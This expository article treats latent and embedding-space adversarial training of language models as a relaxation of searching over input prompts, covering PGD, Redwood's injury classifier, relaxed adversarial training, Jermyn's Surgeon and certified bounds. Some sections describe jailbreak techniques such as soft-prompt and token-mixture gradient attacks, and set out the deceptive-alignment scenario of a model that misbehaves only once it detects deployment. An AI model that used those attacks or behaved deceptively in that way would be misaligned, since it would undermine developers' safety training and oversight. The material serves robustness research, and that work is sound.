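# Latent and Embedding-Space Adversarial Training as a Relaxation of Input Search

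## Adversarial training and why text is hard to search

Embedding-space adversarial training and latent adversarial training are two methods for making a neural network behave well on inputs that its developers cannot find or cannot write down. Ordinary adversarial training (AT) searches for inputs on which a model fails, such as prompts that draw dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, and trains the model to handle them properly. The two newer methods leave the inputs unchanged and instead change numbers inside the network until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the change. Searching through numbers takes far less computation than searching through text, but users can enter only text and cannot make these changes directly.

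### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer index in a fixed vocabulary. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a 20-token prompt is about 80 characters, or one line of print.

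The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. That vector is the token's embedding, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. After this, the network works only with vectors.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language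 Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

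$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

The model samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. The model's hidden activations, or latent state, are the numbers it computes between its input and output.

An adversary can intervene at three places along this path, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives them in the order in which researchers took them up:

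- the tokens, by choosing different text;
- the embeddings, by adding a vector to each one before the first layer reads it;
- the hidden activations, by adding a vector to the residual stream at one or more intermediate layers.

Someone typing into a deployed chatbot controls only the tokens. A developer who holds the weights can intervene at all three.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training in its modern form comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a single optimisation problem, which for $n$ training examples reads:

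$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, such as an image, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the adversary's change to the example, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on each example. The outer minimization chooses the weights that make the average of these losses over the data as small as possible.

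Usually $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation up to some size $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues measured size by the largest change to any one pixel. Work on perturbations inside language models mostly uses the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector.

What makes this formulation attractive is the guarantee. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack succeeds. The guarantee says nothing about changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it also depends on solving the inner maximisation, for which neural networks offer no general method. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD):

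1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each number in the input whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. With an L2 budget this means shrinking $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$. Then return to step 2.

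In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The weights stay fixed while PGD runs. An ordinary training step then updates them, using the perturbed input instead of the clean one.

The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though they conceded that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Under the strongest attacks, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR10. So even where gradient search works well, training against it can leave most examples open to attack.

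For language models the inner problem becomes a search for a prompt. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, define the worst prompt, here called $x'$, in a way that amounts to

$$x' = \arg\max_{z \in B} \; p_\theta(y \mid z),$$

where $y$ is a harmful answer to some harmful request, $B$ is the set of prompts $z$ that the adversary may try in order to obtain it, and $p_\theta(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to prompt $z$. Training then raises the probability of a safe answer to $x'$ and lowers that of the harmful one. A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests intact, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly.

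### Why gradients do not carry over to tokens

A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image, but tokens can't be changed in small steps. Entries 5,000 and 5,001 in a vocabulary may stand for unrelated pieces of text, and there is no token halfway between them. One can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, but a small step along it almost always ends at a point that isn't any token's embedding. Getting back to text requires jumping to an actual token, and the gradient only predicts the effect of small moves.

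Testing every prompt is infeasible. With 128,256 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are $128{,}256^{20} \approx 1.45 \times 10^{102}$ possible prompts, and checking a trillion per second would take about $10^{90}$ seconds. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a tester cannot skip them because nonsensical suffixes are among the known ways to break a model's safety training. Even replacing a single token in one 20-token prompt gives more than 2.5 million variants.

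*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out a further difficulty: nobody has a good definition of a small change to text. Changing each pixel of an image by a few brightness levels leaves it looking the same to a person, but inserting the word "not" changes only one token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Even with a good definition, searching only for small changes to the training data would be of little use to a developer who wants a model never to misbehave, since the dangerous prompt may resemble nothing in that data.

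Text attacks are still possible. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock" and describes an optimiser that combines gradient guidance with random search, using gradients to find promising token replacements and trial runs to choose among them. The obstacle is the computation required, which adversarial training multiplies because each training step needs fresh attacks on the latest version of the model.

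In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use text-based adversarial training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will process. They estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one GPU-minute per example, so their 19,157 training examples would require roughly 320 GPU-hours for the attacks alone. They used language models as attackers instead. For every training example, one model proposed eight injections and a second model scored how well each had worked. They repeated this for 30 rounds, making 240 attempts per example. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, in addition to the calls to the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks.

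Two search methods not used in training, with up to 800 attempts per case, succeeded on 89.1% and 84.6% of cases against an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign. Against the new model, they succeeded on about 12%, although part of the improvement came from a new loss function that Chen and colleagues introduced at the same time. They also tried perturbing embeddings instead of text, which was faster, but they did not find it effective.

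### Redwood Research's injury filter

An earlier project, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), tested how far people could get by searching inputs with the help of tools. The researchers, all but one of them then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, used a deliberately simple task as a stand-in for avoiding catastrophe. A language model continued fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject every continuation in which a character was injured. The adversary could write anything, however far it strayed from the training data.

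Contractors first wrote examples by hand that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more. For the last round, the team built a rewriting tool that highlighted the tokens that most influenced the classifier's score and offered plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. After the classifier was trained on the resulting examples, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On about 100,000 ordinary examples, 2,447 of them injurious, the classifier missed two injurious examples before adversarial training and two after.

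Deliberate search found failures far more cheaply than random sampling. Redwood Research estimated in its May 2022 report on the project that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000, while a contractor using the tool could find one for $8. Most of that saving came from searching deliberately, since the tool made contractors only about 1.5 times as fast.

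In a retrospective that September, Redwood Research wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. After the paper came out, one of its authors used the tool to write, in around 40 minutes, a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%. Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable on other examples. It did not take these results as proof that the approach fails, because the classifier was small, the contractors mostly submitted borderline injuries, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with its best tool.

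### The inputs that are hardest to stage

The injury classifier failed by accident, because it did not understand some sentences. The project was motivated by a different worry, that a model might behave well wherever misbehaviour would be caught and badly where it would succeed. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned. It pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training because training would otherwise correct it. Redwood warned in its May 2022 report that such a model might look for signs that training is over. Good behaviour on every test would then be weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment, and the most important inputs would be the hardest for testers to simulate.

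In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, project lead Daniel Ziegler described two forms this could take. The model could misbehave only after a striking change in its inputs makes it clear that it has been deployed. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that a failure is unlikely during training but likely over the much longer period of deployment. If it fails on one prompt in ten million, a million test prompts would have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while a billion prompts in deployment would produce about a hundred failures.

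A tester may know exactly what input triggers a failure but be unable to construct it. Redwood's example, which it called contrived, is a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Each block takes a great deal of computation to produce, so nobody can forge the missing years for a test. A better algorithm for searching text would not help, because the adversary already knows what the trigger is but cannot produce it. Redwood proposed relaxing the adversary's task by accepting "pseudo-inputs", descriptions that stand in for inputs nobody can construct.

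An adversary can also search over the model's internal state. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a language model as a function $f$ from text to hidden activations, followed by a function $g$ from those activations to a distribution over outputs. The adversary replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x) + \delta$ and keeps the length of $\delta$ within a budget. Because activations are continuous, the adversary can use PGD as it does on pixels, without having to construct an input text that produces the perturbed activations.

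With images, though, the perturbed input $x + \delta$ is itself an image that anyone can give to the classifier. The perturbed state $f(x) + \delta$ is not a prompt, and $f$ may not produce it from any prompt. A $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave may therefore reveal a failure that some real input would trigger, or it may only put the model in a state that no real input produces.

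## What it means to relax the search for bad inputs

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed training models against descriptions of inputs, or pseudo-inputs, an idea Redwood Research later took up. The adversary describes a kind of situation, such as "the input contains a valid blockchain that runs to 2030", which it can do even if it cannot forge such a blockchain. An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave in that situation, and if so, training penalises the model.

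Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, developed the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The penalty applies to "unacceptable" behaviour, which is a narrower category than poor performance. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does achieving nothing of interest. Christiano set two conditions for a workable class of pseudo-inputs:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
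- It must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one.

These conditions conflict because allowing more kinds of description makes the adversary's task easier and the model's task harder. "An input that contains X" is a legitimate pseudo-input, but "any input that would make the model murderous" is not, because every model fails on it by definition, however well trained.

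### Weighting a failure by its probability

In the version Hubinger started from, the overseer is an amplified copy of the model, such as a human who can consult the model while answering questions about it. The overseer names the pseudo-input on which the model seems most likely to behave unacceptably, then judges, yes or no, whether it would. Hubinger saw two weaknesses in this. Someone has to write rules that exclude unfair descriptions, and a yes-or-no answer gives the same weight to a failure that will probably never happen as to one that will happen every day.

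He therefore treated a pseudo-input $\alpha$ as a property that any given input either has or lacks, and approximated the chance of unacceptable behaviour $C$ in deployment by

$$P(C) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha)\,P(C \mid \alpha).$$

Here $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input drawn from deployment has the property, and $P(C \mid \alpha)$ is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that has it. The training penalty is the overseer's estimate of this product for the pseudo-input that the adversary proposes. There is no longer any need to ban unfair descriptions, because $P(\alpha)$ is tiny for situations that rarely arise.

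The product can never exceed the true probability. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\alpha)\,P(C \mid \alpha) = P(C \text{ and } \alpha) \le P(C),$$

and the shortfall is the probability of failures that lack the property. It vanishes when $C$ implies $\alpha$, meaning that every failing input has the property.

Suppose a model fails on one deployment input in ten million, always on inputs with a long blockchain. If one input in two million contains such a blockchain and the model fails on a fifth of those, the probability that an input fits the description times the probability that the model fails on it is $\frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5}$, exactly the overall failure rate of one in ten million. Adding "and is in English" to the description lowers the product if some of the failing inputs are in other languages. In a footnote, Hubinger asks for a pseudo-input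 that picks out the failing inputs and no others, but the product can be exact without this, since the model behaves well on four-fifths of the inputs that the blockchain description covers.

By the same reasoning, the trivial pseudo-input "any input" is exact too. Its first factor is 1 and its second is $P(C)$, the unknown quantity. An adversary could always propose it and be right, so the hard part is estimating $P(C \mid \alpha)$. Hubinger acknowledged that his formula moves much of the work from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities. A well-chosen pseudo-input still helps, because a failure rate of one in five is far easier to estimate than a rate of one in ten million.

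Testing the model's behaviour gives only a weak estimate. Hubinger worked out the case in which deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs and every failure rate is equally likely beforehand. After $n$ acceptable tests, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in $m$ deployment uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

A million clean tests followed by a million uses leave a risk of about 50%. Reducing that risk to 1% takes about 99 tests for every use. This result doesn't apply if the model can tell deployment from testing, and no test is possible when nobody can produce an input with property $\alpha$. Hubinger concluded that the overseer would have to understand the model's internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody can stage, and should assume a substantial risk until then. He knew of no method that could provide this understanding.

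### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of the estimation problem small enough that they could measure the true answers. They fixed a distribution of prompts, named one token as the unwanted output, and asked how often a small transformer with one, two or four layers would rank that token first. To measure this, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ random prompts, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

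Importance sampling methods search for prompts that produce the token by drawing from a distribution $q$ that favours them. They weight each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution, to correct for sampling from $q$ instead of $p$. If they find no such prompts, the estimate is zero.

The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the unwanted token. It records the model's activations on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them, and computes how much of that distribution falls where the model would output that token. The more accurate of its two versions, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns $n$ recorded vectors into $n^2$ synthetic ones, so 65,536 recorded vectors gave about 4.3 billion.

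Importance sampling, which searches inputs, was more accurate at all three model sizes. Wu and Hilton gave a theoretical case in which searching inputs would do worse. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$ by treating the outputs as random.

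Gradient descent can also train the model to lower an estimate of this kind. With importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training on the prompts the search finds. With QLD, the model trains against synthetic activations, most of which no prompt has produced. Wu and Hilton pointed out that latent adversarial training (LAT) shares this advantage and can work even when searching for inputs is hard.

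Their experiments were much simpler than Christiano's problem. The tokens in each prompt were independent of one another, and the "failure" was a single token, which a developer could simply filter out. For a deceptively aligned model, they suggested a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that an aligned model could not meet it by accident on one of the many strange inputs.

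### Jermyn's Surgeon

Christiano suggested in 2018 that an adversary might control part of a model's internal computation. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this into a concrete scheme and presented it as a form of relaxed adversarial training. An adversary called the Surgeon alters the activations of the model, called the Agent, to make it perform badly, and training then updates the Agent to perform well despite the changes. If the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, the Surgeon can cause the misbehavior without the solution, provided it finds the activations through which the solution would trigger it.

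Most of Jermyn's post concerns how to restrain the Surgeon, which would otherwise always win. If the aim is that a model never outputs the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can push the activations straight towards that word, and no amount of training would help. Jermyn proposed these limits:

- The Surgeon may not touch the last few layers.
- It may change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%.
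- The size of each change has a cap. Adding 5 to an activation might be fine, but a sufficiently extreme change to even one can wreck the output in uninformative ways.
- The Surgeon itself should be much simpler than the Agent, closer to a fuzzer (a program that feeds other software altered data until something breaks) than to a second neural network that might have aims of its own.

He expected researchers to find the right settings by experimenting on small models, starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent improved. Limits that are too loose are easy to notice because the Surgeon wins every time, but overly tight ones are harder to spot because a Surgeon that never wins may be facing a safe model or may be unable to reach the dangerous states.

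A reader of the post gave an example of this, in which the switch is a single activation that jumps from very small to very large. A cap on each activation would prevent the Surgeon from making that change. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones, and Jermyn agreed with the concern. Another reader asked whether training might teach the Agent to scramble its internal computations so that the Surgeon could not find anything to alter. Jermyn conceded that there would be some pressure to do this, but he hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn. He also thought the method could do nothing about a model that was already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start of training.

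### A norm bound in place of a probability

Jermyn's limits have no counterpart to $P(\alpha)$. To see what is missing, take any region $U$ of latent space and turn it into a pseudo-input: "an input that puts the model into a state in $U$". With $f$ again standing for the part of the network that turns text into hidden activations, Hubinger's product becomes

$$P(f(x) \in U)\; P(C \mid f(x) \in U).$$

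If no deployment input leads into $U$, failures there contribute nothing, however bad they are. LAT drops the first factor. It allows every state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a training state and gives a failure there full weight, regardless of how often, if ever, deployment inputs lead to that state.

Limiting the length of a perturbation implicitly assumes that states close to real ones are plausible. Distance is a rough guide at best, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Of two perturbations with the same length, one can lead to an ordinary state and the other to a state far from any that text produces.

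Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searched activation space with a probability in place of a norm bound. They worked on Wu and Hilton's estimation problem, at the last point in the network before it computes scores for the next token. Their method, GA-AMLS, goes roughly like this:

1. Fit a probability distribution to activations recorded on ordinary prompts, and draw a population of states from it.
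2. Discard the states furthest from producing the unwanted token, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move the copies by small random steps that favour states with a high probability under the fitted distribution, without letting them fall back below the level already reached.
4. Repeat until the survivors produce the token, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

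If half the population survives each round, thirty rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a billion, even though no single round has to find anything that rare.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the activations that real prompts produce. The estimate can be too high if the distribution gives weight to activations that prompts never produce, and too low if it gives too little weight to those they do. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates rare events, which they attributed to its treating the two parts of each vector as independent when they are only uncorrelated. When they scored overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate.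 A developer looking for catastrophic failures may prefer that bias, even though it means investigating some failures that do not exist.

### When a latent search is a relaxation

In optimisation, "relaxation" has a stricter meaning than in most of this literature. Relaxing a maximisation problem means replacing its set of candidates with a larger set that contains all of them, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one.

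Applied to a language model, let $X$ be the set of prompts that it could receive, and let $R$ be the set of reachable states, the states $f(x)$ that these prompts produce. A state here means the residual stream at every token position at one layer, since the later layers read nothing else. Let $L(h)$ be the loss when the later layers continue from state $h$. Searching a set $S$ of latent states is a relaxation of input search if $S$ contains all of $R$. It then follows that

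$$\max_{h \in S} L(h) \;\ge\; \max_{h \in R} L(h) \;=\; \max_{x \in X} L(f(x)).$$

If the worst state in $S$ is harmless, every prompt is harmless.

A latent search can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm by finding a failing state in $S$ that no prompt produces, or it can miss a failure that some prompt triggers. A miss occurs either because the failing state lies outside $S$ or because it lies inside $S$ but PGD ends at a different point. Ensuring that $S$ contains $R$ rules out only the first cause. To rule out the second, a developer needs to solve the maximisation exactly or prove an upper bound on the loss.

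LAT searches the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the states of its training prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$. These balls almost always contain unreachable states. Each prompt produces one state, so prompts of limited length produce finitely many, while a ball contains infinitely many points. Computer rounding makes the number of points in a ball finite, but that number can still far exceed the number of prompts. Letting each of 4,096 numbers take just two neighbouring values gives $2^{4096}$ states, while there are only about $2^{339}$ prompts of 20 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary.

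The balls usually leave out reachable states as well. Let

$$\rho = \max_{x \in X} \; \min_i \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert$$

be the distance from the most isolated reachable state to its nearest training state. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\rho$, every reachable state lies in some ball. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the most isolated state lies in none. The balls therefore contain $R$ exactly when $\varepsilon \ge \rho$. Measuring $\rho$ would mean finding the prompt whose state is furthest from the training data, which is another search over all inputs. It is also likely to be large where it matters, since a dangerous prompt may resemble nothing the developer has collected.

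Raising $\varepsilon$ too far violates Christiano's first condition. Suppose one training prompt asks for a cake recipe and another for the summary of a contract. If their states are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the two balls overlap, and the adversary can move both states to the same point. The later layers would then have to produce both a recipe and a summary from the same state, which they cannot do. So $\varepsilon$ has to stay below half the distance between the closest training states that need different answers. A rule that applies to every input, such as never printing a certain phrase, doesn't create this conflict. But whether an answer is harmful often depends on the question, and developers also want ordinary questions answered correctly.

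### A two-token example

A toy model shows both mistakes. A prompt consists of two tokens, each with the value −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the latent state $h$ is their sum. The 16 possible prompts produce nine states, the integers from −4 to 4. The model fails when $h$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and when $h$ is 3.5 or more. Only the prompt (2, 2), with $h = 4$, triggers a failure. The developer has training prompts at $h = 0$ and $h = 1$ and searches every point within $\varepsilon$ of either state.

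| Budget $\varepsilon$ | States searched | Failure at 0.4–0.6 | Failure of the prompt (2, 2) | Reachable states left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.7 to 1.7 | found (false alarm) | missed | seven of nine |
| 3 | −3 to 4 | found (false alarm) | found | −4 |
| 4 | −4 to 5 | found (false alarm) | found | none |

With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the search finds only a failure that no user can trigger. Training might remove that failure and leave (2, 2) as dangerous as before. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the search finds both failures, though (2, 2) lies at the edge of the budget. This search is still not a relaxation, because it leaves out $h = -4$, which the prompt (−2, −2) produces, and would miss a failure there. The search includes every $h$ that a prompt can produce only once $\varepsilon$ reaches 4, the value of $\rho$ in this example.

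A budget of 2.6 falls between these cases. The search covers −2.6 to 3.6, which leaves out $h = 4$ but includes failures from 3.5 to 3.6. By the strict definitions, these are false alarms because no prompt can produce those states, and the failure of (2, 2) is a miss. But they may still point to a real problem, since they belong to the same failing region as (2, 2), and training that corrects the model at 3.6 may well correct it at 4 too.

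Hubinger's formula distinguishes the two regions without a budget. If all 16 prompts are equally likely, the state has zero probability of being between 0.4 and 0.6, so that region contributes nothing. The state has a 1/16 probability of being at least 3.5, where the model always fails, so the product is 1/16, which is the true failure rate. Calculating these probabilities required a complete list of the prompts, which nobody has for a real model.

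### Certified training

Bounds on the token values also give containment in the toy model. Every token value lies between −2 and 2, so the sum of two lies between −4 and 4. This interval contains all nine reachable states, and we can find it without using training prompts, setting a budget or listing the possible sums. Certified training applies the same kind of reasoning to neural networks, mostly image classifiers.

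Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, consider all images that differ from a given image by at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel. The final activations these images produce form a set with a complicated shape, which is hard to search exactly. Wong and Kolter enclose this set in a larger, convex set (without dents or holes), over which they can prove limits on the worst case.

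Their construction replaces each ReLU, a network component that outputs its input $\hat z$ if positive and zero otherwise. Given that $\hat z$ lies between a lower limit $\ell < 0$ and an upper limit $u > 0$, they let the output $z$ be any number that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad -u\hat z + (u-\ell)z \le -u\ell.$$

For an input of 0, the true output is 0, but with $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$ these conditions permit any output from 0 to 0.5. The true output is always among the permitted ones, so the enlarged set contains every reachable state, along with states that no image produces.

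The search for the worst state in the enlarged set is now a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one exactly for every image and every wrong label would still take too long. Wong and Kolter instead compute a guaranteed limit on the worst case with a single backward pass through a modified copy of the network, and train the network to improve that limit. This removes both causes of misses, because the set contains every reachable state and the proof does not depend on a gradient search finding the worst one.

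Wong and Kolter trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, whose test error is provably below 5.8% against any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The method can still flag a harmless image because of an internal state that no allowed change to the image would produce. They warn that loose bounds $\ell$ and $u$ give the adversary too much freedom to reach such states in later layers.

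Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, came closer to LAT by running an adversary inside the convex sets. The adversary searches the verifier's convex relaxation for points that make verification fail, and the network is then trained on those points. On CIFAR10, the network classified 78.4% of the original images correctly. The verifier certified 60.5% of images against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, compared with 54.0% for the best concurrent method. The other 17.9% were classified correctly but could not be certified. Some of these may have real adversarial versions, while others may have none within the allowed changes even though the verifier could not prove it.

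Both guarantees cover the images within a fixed distance of a given image. A developer who wants a language model never to misbehave would have to specify a much larger set of inputs, such as all prompts up to a certain length. It is easy to enclose every token's embedding in a box that spans each coordinate's range in the embedding matrix. But the box also contains an enormous number of vectors that are not token embeddings, and the sets enclosing each layer's possible outputs tend to get looser with each layer. Wong and Kolter found that even on small image networks, simple layer-by-layer bounds were typically many orders of magnitude looser than their own.

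## Perturbing embeddings instead of choosing tokens

The relaxation closest to searching over text leaves the network unchanged and lets the adversary replace the input token embeddings with other vectors. The adversary can then use the gradient to adjust each vector to make a chosen answer more likely.

### Balls, soft prompts and mixtures

How far this departs from searching real prompts depends on which vectors the adversary may use. One option is to start from a real prompt and add a small vector to each token's embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built continuous adversarial training (CAT) on this idea. For a prompt with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and embeddings $E(v_i)$, the adversary may feed the network

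$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad \text{with } \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

They chose $\varepsilon$ relative to the average length of a model's token embeddings, and used 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. If this means 5% of an embedding's length, a ball of that radius around one token is unlikely to contain another, because two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, or 28 times the radius. The search then covers only one real prompt, the one it started from, along with many vectors that don't correspond to any text. Almost every prompt lies outside this region, so the search is not strictly a relaxation of input search.

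A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors with no such limit. The set of all soft prompts of a given length contains every real prompt of that length, so searching it is a true relaxation of searching over real prompts. However, the set is far too large to train against. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the budget, the attack drove the loss on harmful answers to zero for every model they tested, including those they had trained to resist attacks.

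Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also use soft prompts as a real attack, because they can enter embeddings directly instead of text. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks bypassed safety training more efficiently than text attacks or further training did, and also recovered information that developers had tried to make models forget.

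In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) searched for real prompts using a set that lies between these two. Each position holds a weighted average of real tokens' embeddings, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A real prompt is the special case in which one token at each position has all the weight, so this set also contains every prompt of the given length. It excludes vectors that no weighted average of real tokens' embeddings can produce.

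### Why rounding undoes the attack

An adversary has to turn the vectors back into tokens to use these results against a deployed chatbot. If each perturbation stays within a small ball around the original embedding, the nearest token is the original one, so rounding returns the original prompt. The nearest tokens to a soft prompt may be too far away for the gradient to predict how rounding will change the loss.

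A less obvious problem with mixtures is that one can succeed as an attack even when none of its tokens does, because networks are nonlinear. Suppose a prompt has one position, the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings −1 and 1, and the model's loss on the harmful answer is $e^2$, where $e$ is the embedding it receives. The adversary wants this loss to be low. An equal mixture gives $e = 0$ and a loss of 0, the lowest possible, while either token alone gives a loss of 1, the highest of any mixture. In a 20-token prompt, rounding each mixture to a single token also changes all 20 positions at once.

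Earlier gradient attacks on mixtures had largely failed against models with safety training. Geisler and colleagues made them work by keeping the mixtures close to real tokens throughout the search:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the weights, and take a step that lowers the loss.
2. Move the weights at each position to the nearest values that are non-negative and add up to 1. This sets many of them to exactly zero.
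3. If the weight is still spread over too many tokens, concentrate it. The measure of spread is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the weight of token $i$. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and 0.5 for an even split between two.
4. Round each position to its heaviest token, run the model on the resulting prompt, and save that prompt if it is the best so far. Then go back to step 1 with the unrounded weights.

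Because of step 4, the method selects prompts by how well they work after rounding. On the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct, the search narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around 10. With 60 seconds of computing per prompt, it jailbroke Vicuna-7B on 87% of harmful requests, compared with 40% for an older gradient method and 83% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided token search. Most of the improvement over the older gradient method came from the choice of search set, and step 3 added little. The search still sometimes ran for many iterations without finding a better real prompt, and Geisler and colleagues concluded that effective real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

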